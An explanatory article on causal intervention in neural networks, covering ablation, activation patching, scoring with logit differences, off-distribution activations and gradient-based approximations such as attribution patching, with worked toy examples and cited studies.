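# Causal intervention at intermediate layers of deep networks and how its effects reach the output

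## Layers, feature maps and causal intervention

In a causal intervention at an intermediate layer, a researcher runs a trained neural network on an input, changes part of its activity at that layer, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and records how those layers and the final output change. The input and the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same. Neuroscientists do something similar when they silence or stimulate a brain region and observe the effect on behaviour. In machine learning, the aim is to find out which parts of a network its answers depend on, and at what depth. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that take in a picture and produce one score for each class on a fixed list.

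### How an image classifier computes

A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the typical layer of a convolutional network as a sequence of operations, starting with convolution. A filter, a small grid of learned weights, slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the local pattern resembles the filter. A rectifier, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), then replaces every negative sum with zero. Some layers finish with max pooling, which shrinks the output by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

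Each filter produces a grid of values called a feature map, or channel. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, describe it as a two-dimensional grid of artificial neurons, each of which indicates how well the input at its location matches the filter. "Unit" can mean either a single neuron or, in a convolutional layer, a whole feature map. Each filter in the next layer spans all the maps in the layer before, so one later map can combine many earlier ones.

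Intervention studies often use VGG-16, a convolutional network that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) presented in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It takes a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through 13 convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters. Five pooling steps each halve the width and height, from 224 down to 7, while the number of feature maps grows from 64 to 512. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron receives every value from the layer below. The last layer produces 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

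Later layers can respond to large patterns even though each filter is small. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two stacked 3 × 3 layers cover a 5 × 5 window of their input, and three cover 7 × 7. Pooling widens the window much faster. A single value in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 depends on a window 196 pixels across, which is most of the picture.

Simply stacking more layers stops working at some point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one made more errors (28.54% against 27.94% on held-out images), and that it did worse even on the images it had trained on. Their remedy was the residual connection, a link that adds a block's input to its output:

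y = F(x) + x

Here x is what the block receives and F(x) is what its layers compute from it. With these links, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The team then trained networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs used in these tests, and explored networks of more than 1,000 layers on a smaller image set, CIFAR-10. These networks are called ResNets. Because of the link, setting F(x) to zero gives y = x, so the next block still receives everything the earlier layers computed, whereas setting a whole layer of VGG-16 to zero cuts the only route from the picture to the logits.

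The vision transformer, or ViT, does without convolutional layers altogether. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches and turned each patch into a list of numbers, a token. In the 12-layer base model with 16 × 16 patches, a 224 × 224 picture gives 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. The network adds one further token that corresponds to no patch, the class token or CLS token. Each layer then updates all the tokens twice. Leaving out a normalisation step, and writing h_l for the tokens after layer l, the updates are:

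u_l = h_{l−1} + Attention(h_{l−1})

h_l = u_l + MLP(u_l)

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small fully connected network, works on each token separately. Both additions are residual connections.

The classification step uses only the final state of the CLS token, so a change to a patch token can reach the logits only if attention in a later layer carries it into the CLS token. A change to the patch tokens after the last layer has no effect on the logits. In a convolutional network such as VGG-16, a change at one position in an early layer reaches only the neighbouring positions in the next layer, whereas a single attention step can carry a change in one patch to every other token.

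### The hierarchy hypothesis

The layers of these networks are widely thought to form a hierarchy, with edges, colours and textures represented near the input and object parts and whole objects near the output. Early visual evidence came from Zeiler and Fergus, who traced strong activations back to the image patterns that caused them. In their network, the second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, compare this with the brain's visual pathway, where neurons' preferred stimuli also become larger and more complex from stage to stage. They add that some units, particularly in the middle layers, have no preferred pattern that people can meaningfully name.

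Transformers also seem to progress from simple features to complex ones. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), annotators labelled about 6,600 features across all layers of three vision transformers and found that they generally progressed from colours and lines to objects. Early features followed the patch grid. For example, one detector of L-shaped corners failed when the same corner fell across several patches. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports that the progression continues to whole scenes in the deepest layers of a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

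Finer orderings are harder to establish. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict properties of each patch from a ViT's activations. Object boundaries were easiest to predict at layers 5 and 6, and Sanghavi places distance from the camera later, at layer 8. But the reported error for distance is identical to four decimal places at layers 5 and 8, so there is very little evidence for the claimed delay of two to three layers.

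The feature hierarchy suggests that damage to an early feature map should affect many classes, because edges and textures occur in pictures of almost everything. The effect must also pass through many later layers, any of which might shrink or magnify it. Damage to a late map that responds to dog faces should matter mainly for dogs, and its effect should be more direct because few layers remain before the logits. The hierarchy only describes what units respond to, so these predictions also assume that later layers use those responses in the obvious way. Residual connections make the predictions less certain still, because they can carry early features through many layers with little alteration.

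### Why observation is not enough

A unit can respond to an object without the classifier depending on that unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) pose this problem with a unit that activates on trees, whose activity might be merely a correlation or might have a causal role in the network's answer. Recording the unit on more pictures of trees will not distinguish between these possibilities.

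Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over pictures and measured how the class probabilities changed. They found that the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer did not always respond to the part of the picture that most affected the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on the dog. Covering part of a picture changes every layer at once, so the experiment could not show which maps the classification depended on.

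Probes have the same problem, because a probe may correlate with a concept that the model does not use (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) likewise distinguishes, for language models, between information that an observer can read from the activations and information that the model's behaviour depends on. Even an intervention can leave this dependence untested if the researcher does not measure its effect on the model's output. Sanghavi deleted from the ViT's activations the one direction along which the probe read distance, and the probe's error rose by between 49% and 165%, while deleting random directions made little difference at most layers. This is decent evidence about where the information is, but it leaves open whether the class scores depend on it, because Sanghavi measured the probe's error and not the classification.

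A toy example shows what intervening on a layer adds to recording its activations. Suppose two units, A and B, both take the value 3 on every dog picture and 0 on every cat picture. The dog logit is 2A, and the cat logit is always 4. The dog and cat logits are therefore 6 and 4 on a dog picture, which the network classifies as "dog", and 0 and 4 on a cat picture. Recordings of A and B would be identical, so a probe would predict the animal equally well from either. Setting B to zero during a run on a dog picture leaves the logits unchanged, but setting A to zero changes them to 0 and 4, which flips the answer to "cat". The classification therefore depends only on A, even though both units carry information about dogs.

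When intervening on a single unit has no effect, the unit may be irrelevant, or another unit may duplicate it. Suppose the dog logit in the example is instead 2·max(A, B), which takes one extra ReLU to compute because max(A, B) = A + ReLU(B − A). Silencing either A or B alone now leaves the dog logit at 6, while silencing both reduces it to 0.

### The basic scheme

Nearly all experiments in this field follow one scheme. Let h_l be the activations at layer l, g_l the part of the network after layer l, and z the logits, so that z = g_l(h_l).

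1. Run the network on an input and record h_l and z.
2. Replace h_l with a changed version, h_l′.
3. Run the later layers on the changed version to get z′ = g_l(h_l′).
4. Compare z′ with z.

Methods differ mainly in how they produce h_l′, whether by scaling, silencing, removing or swapping activations, and in how they score the difference. At the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, h_l consists of 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 values, or about 100,000 numbers. Silencing one map means setting only its 196 values to zero. Step 3 also recomputes every layer between l and the output (a downstream layer), and a researcher can compare the new values with the originals to trace the change through the network.

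Intervening on a layer affects only the layers after it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), so changing H₂ alters Y but cannot alter H₁. In the notation above, g₂ is f₃, and g₁ is f₂ followed by f₃. This notation requires h_l to contain everything the later layers receive. In a ResNet, that is true between blocks but not inside one, where the residual connection carries a separate copy of the block's input. In a vision transformer, h_l must include the CLS token as well as the patch tokens.

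Causal intervention is far easier in a network than in a brain. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers can measure every unit's response to any stimulus, inspect all the connection weights, precisely ablate units (remove their contribution), and consult a record of every input the network has ever seen. Silencing one chosen neuron in an animal is technically hard, although they expected light-based stimulation methods to make it easier. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) judges that experimenters have less access to even the simplest animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*, than to artificial networks. Because every part of a network can be recorded, researchers cannot attribute an odd result to inputs from an unrecorded region, as neuroscientists can with a brain.

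Asiaee stresses that a network of this sort has no internal randomness, so the same input with the same intervention always gives the same output. A single comparison of z′ with z therefore contains no measurement noise. Uncertainty enters when a researcher averages over a sample of pictures and interventions and applies the result to a wider population. For an effect scored between 0 and 1, the standard bound that Asiaee uses requires about 740 independently sampled trials to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The researcher also needs to state the population, because mild and severe interventions on the same network can give different averages, each correct for its own population.

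*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which places correlations on the lowest rung and the effects of interventions on the next. If the output changes when a researcher replaces a layer's activations, this supports the claim that intervening there affects the output under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism, or that the effect would carry over to other kinds of input. For example, a result from VGG-16 on photographs of dogs would have to be repeated elsewhere before it could support a broader claim.

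The changed activations can cause problems because they may not be ones that any real image would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it sometimes activates pathways that are inactive for ordinary inputs.

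## Ways to change a layer and measure the effect

The choice of replacement value and the choice of score can each alter which units appear to matter.

### The operations

In this table, a(x) is the activity of the chosen unit or group of units on picture x, and a′ is the value that replaces it.

| Operation | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a′ = 0 | Does the output change when the unit is silent? |
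| Mean ablation | a′ = average of a over many pictures | Does the output change when the unit stops varying from picture to picture? |
| Resample ablation | a′ = a(x_r), with x_r a random picture | Does the output change when the unit carries evidence about some other picture? |
| Added noise | a′ = a(x) + σε, with ε random | How precise does the unit's value need to be? |
| Gain modulation | a′ = βa(x) | Does the output depend on how strongly the unit responds? |
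| Adding a direction | h_l′ = h_l + αv | Does a shift along v move the output towards a given class? |
| Patching, clean into corrupted | a′ = a(x_clean), in a run on x_corrupted | Is this activity enough to restore the answer? |
| Patching, corrupted into clean | a′ = a(x_corrupted), in a run on x_clean | Does the answer fail without this activity? |

Zero ablation and mean ablation both replace a component's output with one fixed value in every run, but they remove different parts of that output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, splits the output into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average on the current input, a(x) = μ + δ(x). Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). For example, a unit whose value is 5 on every picture carries no information about the picture, and mean ablation leaves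 it unchanged. Zero ablation could still do a lot of damage if training has fitted the later layers to that constant 5.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an operation a total ablation if the replacement is independent of the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation meet this definition, but noise and gain modulation do not. A unit that separates dogs from cats does so equally well at half strength, so halving its gain only tests how sensitive later layers are to its strength. Those layers may still use the unit even if halving its gain has no measurable effect. Setting the gain factor β to zero turns gain modulation into zero ablation.

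When an intervention adds noise, the amount can determine the result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scaled the noise to each unit's variance, so that units that normally vary little received little noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, report that noise slightly weaker than the usual amount lets a language model recover the correct answer.

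A direction v is a pattern of activity across many units. It is usually the difference between the average activity on two classes, v = μ_A − μ_B, so adding v to a class-B state should make it look more like class A.

### Restoring and corrupting

Patching needs two matched runs, for example a clean run on a photograph of a dog and a corrupted run on the same scene without the dog. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse, which they call noising, tests whether the clean activity is necessary to maintain the answer.

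The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose again that units A and B are both 3 when a dog is present and 0 otherwise, and that the cat logit is always 4. The table gives the dog logit under two possible rules for combining A and B.

| Dog logit | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean A in corrupted run | Corrupted A in clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·max(A, B) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2·min(A, B) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

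Under the max rule, either unit is enough. Restoring A brings back the answer "dog", and corrupting A changes nothing because B is still intact. Under the min rule, the answer requires both units, so restoring A alone has no effect and corrupting A removes the answer. The noising test alone would therefore miss A in the first network, and the denoising test alone would miss it in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases OR and AND gates. They expect OR gates where components back each other up and AND gates where one component depends on another.

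"Necessary" therefore means only that the answer fails without this activity while everything else stays clean. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both directions as a practical step towards claiming necessity.

A successful restoration is harder to interpret at later layers. Activity from a late layer of the clean run already reflects all the clean processing before it, so restoring one late component can bring the answer back even when many earlier components were essential. Copying the whole of h_l into the corrupted run must reproduce the clean logits exactly, because z = g_l(h_l), so only patches to part of a layer can locate an effect.

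Patching also does not detect what the two runs share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a language model that completes one sentence about Angela Merkel with "Germany" and a matching one about Joe Biden with "America". Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that register that the answer should be a country. They count this as an advantage over ablation, since the researcher can vary one property and hold the others fixed. However, a component can be essential to the task and still show no effect.

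### Scoring the change

Measuring accuracy on each class separately can reveal severe damage to a few classes that barely changes overall accuracy, the share of all pictures that the network classifies correctly. If a test set has 1,000 equally common classes and silencing one unit cuts accuracy on a single dog breed from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points. By that measure, a unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by one percentage point would look far more important, although no class suffers much.

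Both kinds of accuracy change only when the model's answer changes. Two finer measures are the probability of the correct class and the logit difference, which is the correct class's logit minus the logit of another chosen class. With only two classes, a logit difference of d gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

These measures can rank the same units in opposite orders. For example, suppose an easy picture has a logit difference of 6 and a hard one has a logit difference of 1. Silencing unit P lowers only the easy picture's difference, to 3, while silencing unit Q lowers only the hard picture's difference, to −1.

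| Unit silenced | Average fall in logit difference | Average fall in probability of correct class | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 2.2 points | 100% |
| Q | 1.0 | 23.1 points | 50% |

P has a larger effect than Q on logit difference, but Q has about ten times as large an effect as P on probability, and only Q affects accuracy. Both rankings are valid. P supplies more evidence in total, but in cases where the network already had much more than it needed.

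When the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the logits are roughly a linear function of that total, so a component contributes about the same amount to a logit whatever the others contribute. Its effect on a probability depends on the starting value, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The argument is weaker for a convolutional network such as VGG-16, where the logits are linear only in the last hidden layer and earlier changes must pass through several rectifiers.

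The logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit has fallen, even if the correct answer's logit has not risen. A corrupted run is often confident in a wrong answer, so a patch that breaks the network and pushes all the logits closer together looks like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately exposes this. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, which takes little compute compared with running the network, and using accuracy mainly for the final check of a hypothesis.

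Normalised recovery puts patching results on a common scale. If m is any of the measures above,

R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

so R is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it restores the clean result. If the logit difference is 6 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, R is 0.5. The ratio becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted results are close together, and it depends on how the researcher corrupted the run. Li and Janson restored blocks of five attention layers in GPT-2-XL, a language model, as it recalled facts. When they had corrupted the subject of the sentence with noise, the best block recovered 20.2% of the lost probability. When they had replaced the subject with a constant chosen to carry no information, the best block recovered 42.6%. Recovery figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the corruption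 was the same.

### Which value to put in

In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues set more and more feature maps either to zero or to their average over the training set, and found that using the average did significantly more damage. A plausible explanation, which they did not test, is that a rectified feature map is zero wherever its pattern is absent, so later layers often receive zeros, whereas clamping a map to its average adds a faint trace of the pattern to every picture.

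This reasoning fails in transformers, because a component's output has no natural floor at zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a language model's components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that, contrary to the CIFAR-10 result, zero ablation was the harsher method, and a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under it. Its explanation is that all components write to the same running total, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can disturb the input of a later component that matters.

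More recent comparisons, also in language models, suggest that the choice matters less when a researcher removes only a few components:

- *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five attention heads most important for school mathematics problems cost Llama-3.1-8B 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap within the spread between samples.
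- In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), neither value was consistently harsher. Removing the neurons for one domain lowered accuracy there by 8.5 points with zeros and 6.2 with means, but for another domain the figures were 6.2 and 8.0.
- *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when they removed the components that mattered for a prediction. When the experiment instead kept only those components and replaced all the others, the correct prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values.

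Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain why no standard replacement is reliably neutral. They place every replacement value v on a scale set by two matched inputs x and x′ of opposite classes:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the unit's activity on the two inputs, and Δ is its activity on x′ minus its activity on x. On the λ scale, the original activity lies at +1, the activity on the opposite input at −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither class, at 0. Suppose a unit is at 8 on a dog picture and at 6 on the matched cat picture. Setting it to zero gives λ = −7, which is seven times as far from the midpoint as its activity on the real cat picture. If the later layers responded linearly, the zeroed unit would therefore supply very strong evidence for a cat. Setting the unit to its mean is close to neutral on average, but for an individual pair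 with a small contrast, the mean can also lie many times further from the midpoint than either real activity.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activity can do harm. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes later layers respond as if to a different input or in ways they never did in training. Only deletion measures what the component contributed. If a classifier depends entirely on one component to tell x from x′, deleting the information it carries should make the classifier give each class a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's activity from x′ during a run on x makes the classifier certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

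Their remedy, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the network's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. The constant a* gives the lowest expected loss of any constant, and no other total ablation can give a lower one. This is because the expected loss from a random replacement independent of the input is an average of the expected losses from constants. Since a* also contains no information about the input, any additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

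The excess is large in practice. On a task where GPT-2-small must work out which of two people receives an object, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean, so the method takes more compute than the alternatives. Sometimes every constant gives the later layers false information to some extent, and the search may find a value that activates a normally unused mechanism. The mean is already the best constant if the later computation is linear in the component and L is squared error, but deep networks rarely meet these conditions.

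The inequality implies that if zero ablation of a unit causes little damage, optimal ablation would cause no more, so the network can perform the task without information from that unit. Large damage under zero ablation is harder to interpret. Li and Janson consider zero ablation more accurate for networks trained with dropout, which randomly sets units to zero during training, because the later layers of these networks have learned to handle missing units. But dropout also encourages networks to store the same information in several units, which makes any single unit look less important.

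### Off-distribution activations

The main objection to all these methods is that training exposed the later layers only to states that real images produce, so their response to any other state could be arbitrary. If accuracy collapses when a researcher silences a feature map, the main cause may be the unfamiliar state rather than the missing feature. The opposite error is also possible, since a patch can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that the network never normally uses.

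Grant and colleagues prove that unnatural states are hard to avoid when an experiment swaps individual units between inputs. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a disc of radius r. One natural state lies r to the right of the centre and another lies r above it. Taking the first unit's value from the first state and the second unit's value from the second gives a point √2·r from the centre, outside the disc. In general, swaps always stay inside the natural set only if it contains every combination of the units' individual values, which for a convex set means a box with sides parallel to the axes. The theorem does not establish how often swaps leave the natural set or how much this matters. Copying a whole layer from another input avoids the problem because the result is itself a natural state.

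Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods shift the internal states of language models from natural ones: adding a mean difference, replacing activations with an approximate reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a learned combination of units. They used the earth mover's distance, the average distance that one cloud of points must travel to match another. For all three methods, the altered states lay further from the natural states than a comparison sample of natural states did. The researchers stress that this alone does not invalidate the methods.

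Some changes are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a weight matrix W, and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't affect that layer's output. More broadly, a change is harmless to a claim about the final output if it leaves that output the same for every natural state. The same change could still mislead a researcher studying a layer in between, so Grant and colleagues judge harm relative to the claim being tested.

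A shift is harmful when it changes the output through a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a small network reports class A whenever the sum of three rectified units is above zero. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit outputs zero on all four. The mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit now outputs 0.5 while the other two stay at zero. The output changes to A as predicted, but only because of a unit that is inactive on natural class-A states. Adding the same difference to the second class-B state also changes the output to A, but through a unit that is active on a natural class-A state. The same intervention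 can therefore work through a natural pathway on one input and a hidden one on another.

Grant and colleagues point out that the first flip disappears if one moves the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. That mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural states. The network scores it at zero, although it scores both of them above zero. A point between natural states can therefore be as unrepresentative as one outside them, which is a reason for caution about both this check and mean ablation.

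An intervention can also cause harm that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered state still gives class A in most contexts, but a moderate signal from elsewhere, too weak to matter in a natural run, now changes the answer to a third class. Finding all such cases would require testing every context, so Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how far their interventions shift the activations and to repeat the interventions in varied contexts.

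Their remedy applies to interventions that a researcher learns by optimisation. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = ½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½cos(h′, h*)

where h′ is the altered state and h* is the average of natural states that have the properties h′ is meant to have. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the shift without lowering the success rate of the swaps. In a synthetic ten-class task, training on the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned swaps transferred better to classes outside their training set. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller shift lowers the risk of hidden pathways without excluding them, and that the penalty suppresses harmless and harmful shifts alike. It also offers no help with silencing a feature map, where there is nothing to learn.

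A follow-up confirms that the size of the shift is a poor guide to harm. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test sentence in four language models, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. They could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them. They then tested whether distance from natural activations could identify those successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two common distance measures never scored above 0.62 on any task. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on choosing "he" or "she", where successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones.

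Testing the effects on later neurons worked better. Liu and Chen reran each successful intervention while confining every later neuron to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, a case that remains unsolved.

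In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The figure was about 30% for Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, but only when the search for a direction to swap had to avoid the directions the model normally uses. Hidden pathways that the downstream check can detect therefore seem rare for ordinary interventions, at least in these language models. Image classifiers would need to be tested separately, and the same check would suit them because it requires only natural inputs and access to the later layers.

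## How a change passes from one layer to the next

For a small change to a layer's activations, calculus gives a good approximation of what the later layers will do with it. Write d_l = h_l′ − h_l for the change at layer l. Then

d_{l+1} ≈ J_l d_l

where J_l, the layer's Jacobian, is a table of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which unit i of layer l+1 changes as unit j of layer l changes. Applying the rule at every layer up to the last, L, gives

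d_L ≈ J_{L−1} ⋯ J_{l+1} J_l d_l

To predict a single logit z, a researcher needs only one slope per unit. These slopes make up the gradient ∇z, and

Δz ≈ ∇z · d_l

which multiplies each unit's change by its slope and adds up the results. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, supplies all the slopes in one backward pass. The slopes depend on the current activations, so the same change at the same layer can fade on one picture and grow on another.

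### What each operation does to a change

Convolutional and fully connected layers are linear before their rectifiers, so the rule is exact there for changes of any size. As *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) points out, a fully connected layer can pass a change in one input to every output, while a convolution keeps it local. Each 3 × 3 convolution widens the affected patch by one position on every side. Convolutions don't limit the spread across feature maps in this way, so scaling one map can alter every map in the next layer.

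A rectifier has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so a small change passes unaltered through active units and stops at inactive ones. Max pooling passes on a change only if the changed position already holds the largest value in its neighbourhood or the change is large enough to make it the new maximum.

Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, multiplies each feature map by a fixed number after training, so it only rescales a change. Layer normalisation, which vision transformers use, subtracts each token's own average and divides by its own spread. Changing one of a token's 768 numbers therefore shifts all of them slightly, but adding the same amount to all 768 or doubling them all doesn't affect the normalised token.

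With a residual connection, y = F(x) + x, the Jacobian becomes I + J_F, where I is the identity matrix and J_F is the Jacobian of the block's own layers. A change d leaves the block as d + J_F d, so it survives in full even if the block does not respond to it. Two blocks in a row give

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

which is one term for each of the four routes through or around the blocks. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ routes. The block's response can also oppose the change. If J_F d = −0.5d, only half the change remains, which is one way for later layers to compensate for damage.

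*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) measured how strongly a middle layer responded to its actual input, relative to the size of its weights, in trained networks of 20 and 32 layers. Residual networks scored higher than plain ones, which implies that noise disturbs them less, even though the direct route might seem to make them more vulnerable.

### Why a small change can mislead about a large one

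The approximation can fail badly for an ablation. Suppose a layer has two units, h = (2, 1), and the rest of the network computes

u₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

u₂ = ReLU(2h₂ − h₁ − 0.5)

z = 3u₁ + 4u₂

At h = (2, 1), u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 0 because its input is −0.5. The logit z is 3, and its slope with respect to h₁ is also 3. The table compares the true logit with the value predicted from the gradient as h₁ varies and h₂ stays at 1.

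| h₁ | Gain factor β | u₁ | u₂ | True z | Predicted z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | −3 |

Raising h₁ by 10% brings z to exactly the predicted 3.6. Setting h₁ to zero should lower z by 6, but z rises by 3 instead. As h₁ falls, u₂ switches on below 1.5 and u₁ switches off at 1. The gradient at h₁ = 2 doesn't include the effect of u₂, because u₂ is inactive there and has a slope of zero.

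Gain modulation and ablation can therefore give opposite results about whether a unit helps or harms a class, even when both measurements are correct. A 10% change in gain measures the unit's influence while the later layers stay in their current state. Ablation also includes the effect of every later unit that switches on or off as the unit is removed. Gradient-guided modulation, which uses the slopes to choose which units to turn up or down, depends on the changes staying small. Testing several values of β between 0 and 1 would reveal the reversal, and in this example even β = 0.5 shows that the prediction is wrong.

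### Gradient shortcuts and their errors

Silencing or patching the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 one at a time takes 512 partial runs per picture. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a component with activity a in the current run and a′ in the other run, the estimate is

estimated effect = ∇_a M · (a′ − a)

where M is the score, such as a logit difference. One backward pass covers every component in every layer. With a′ = 0, the formula estimates zero ablation as minus the gradient times the activation, which is the −6 in the example above.

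Most measurements of the estimation error come from language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for the connections between components and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. In the outlier the study examined closely, the effect levelled off as the patch moved from the clean value towards the corrupted one.

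The error in attribution patching varies widely between tasks. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% of the full range of effects on a number-comparison task in Gemma-2-2B to 69% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. Such errors can hide important components. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

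Zhang and Wang trace the error to the next terms in the Taylor expansion. Writing δ for a′ − a,

true effect = ∇_a M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where the Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the score, which describe how the slopes themselves change. They found that most of the error comes from bends in the later layers. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature that mattered (r = 0.04), and using it as a correction gave errors above 750%.

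Adding the Hessian term cut the error in the easiest case from 7.4% to 0.6%. But in one task the patches were too large for the expansion, and adding the term raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps lowered it to 18.0%. For factual recall in Pythia-410M, even five steps reduced the error only from 68.7% to 64.4%.

The Hessian correction would not help in the ReLU example, because z is a straight-line function of h₁ between the points where units switch, so its second derivative there is zero. The same is true of the logits of VGG-16, which uses only linear layers, rectifiers and max pooling. Recomputing the gradient along the way does help. If h₁ goes from 2 to 0 in five equal steps, the slopes at the start of each step are 3, 3, −1, −4 and −4, which gives an estimated change in z of +1.2. The true change is +3, so the estimate is still poor, but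 it has the right sign.

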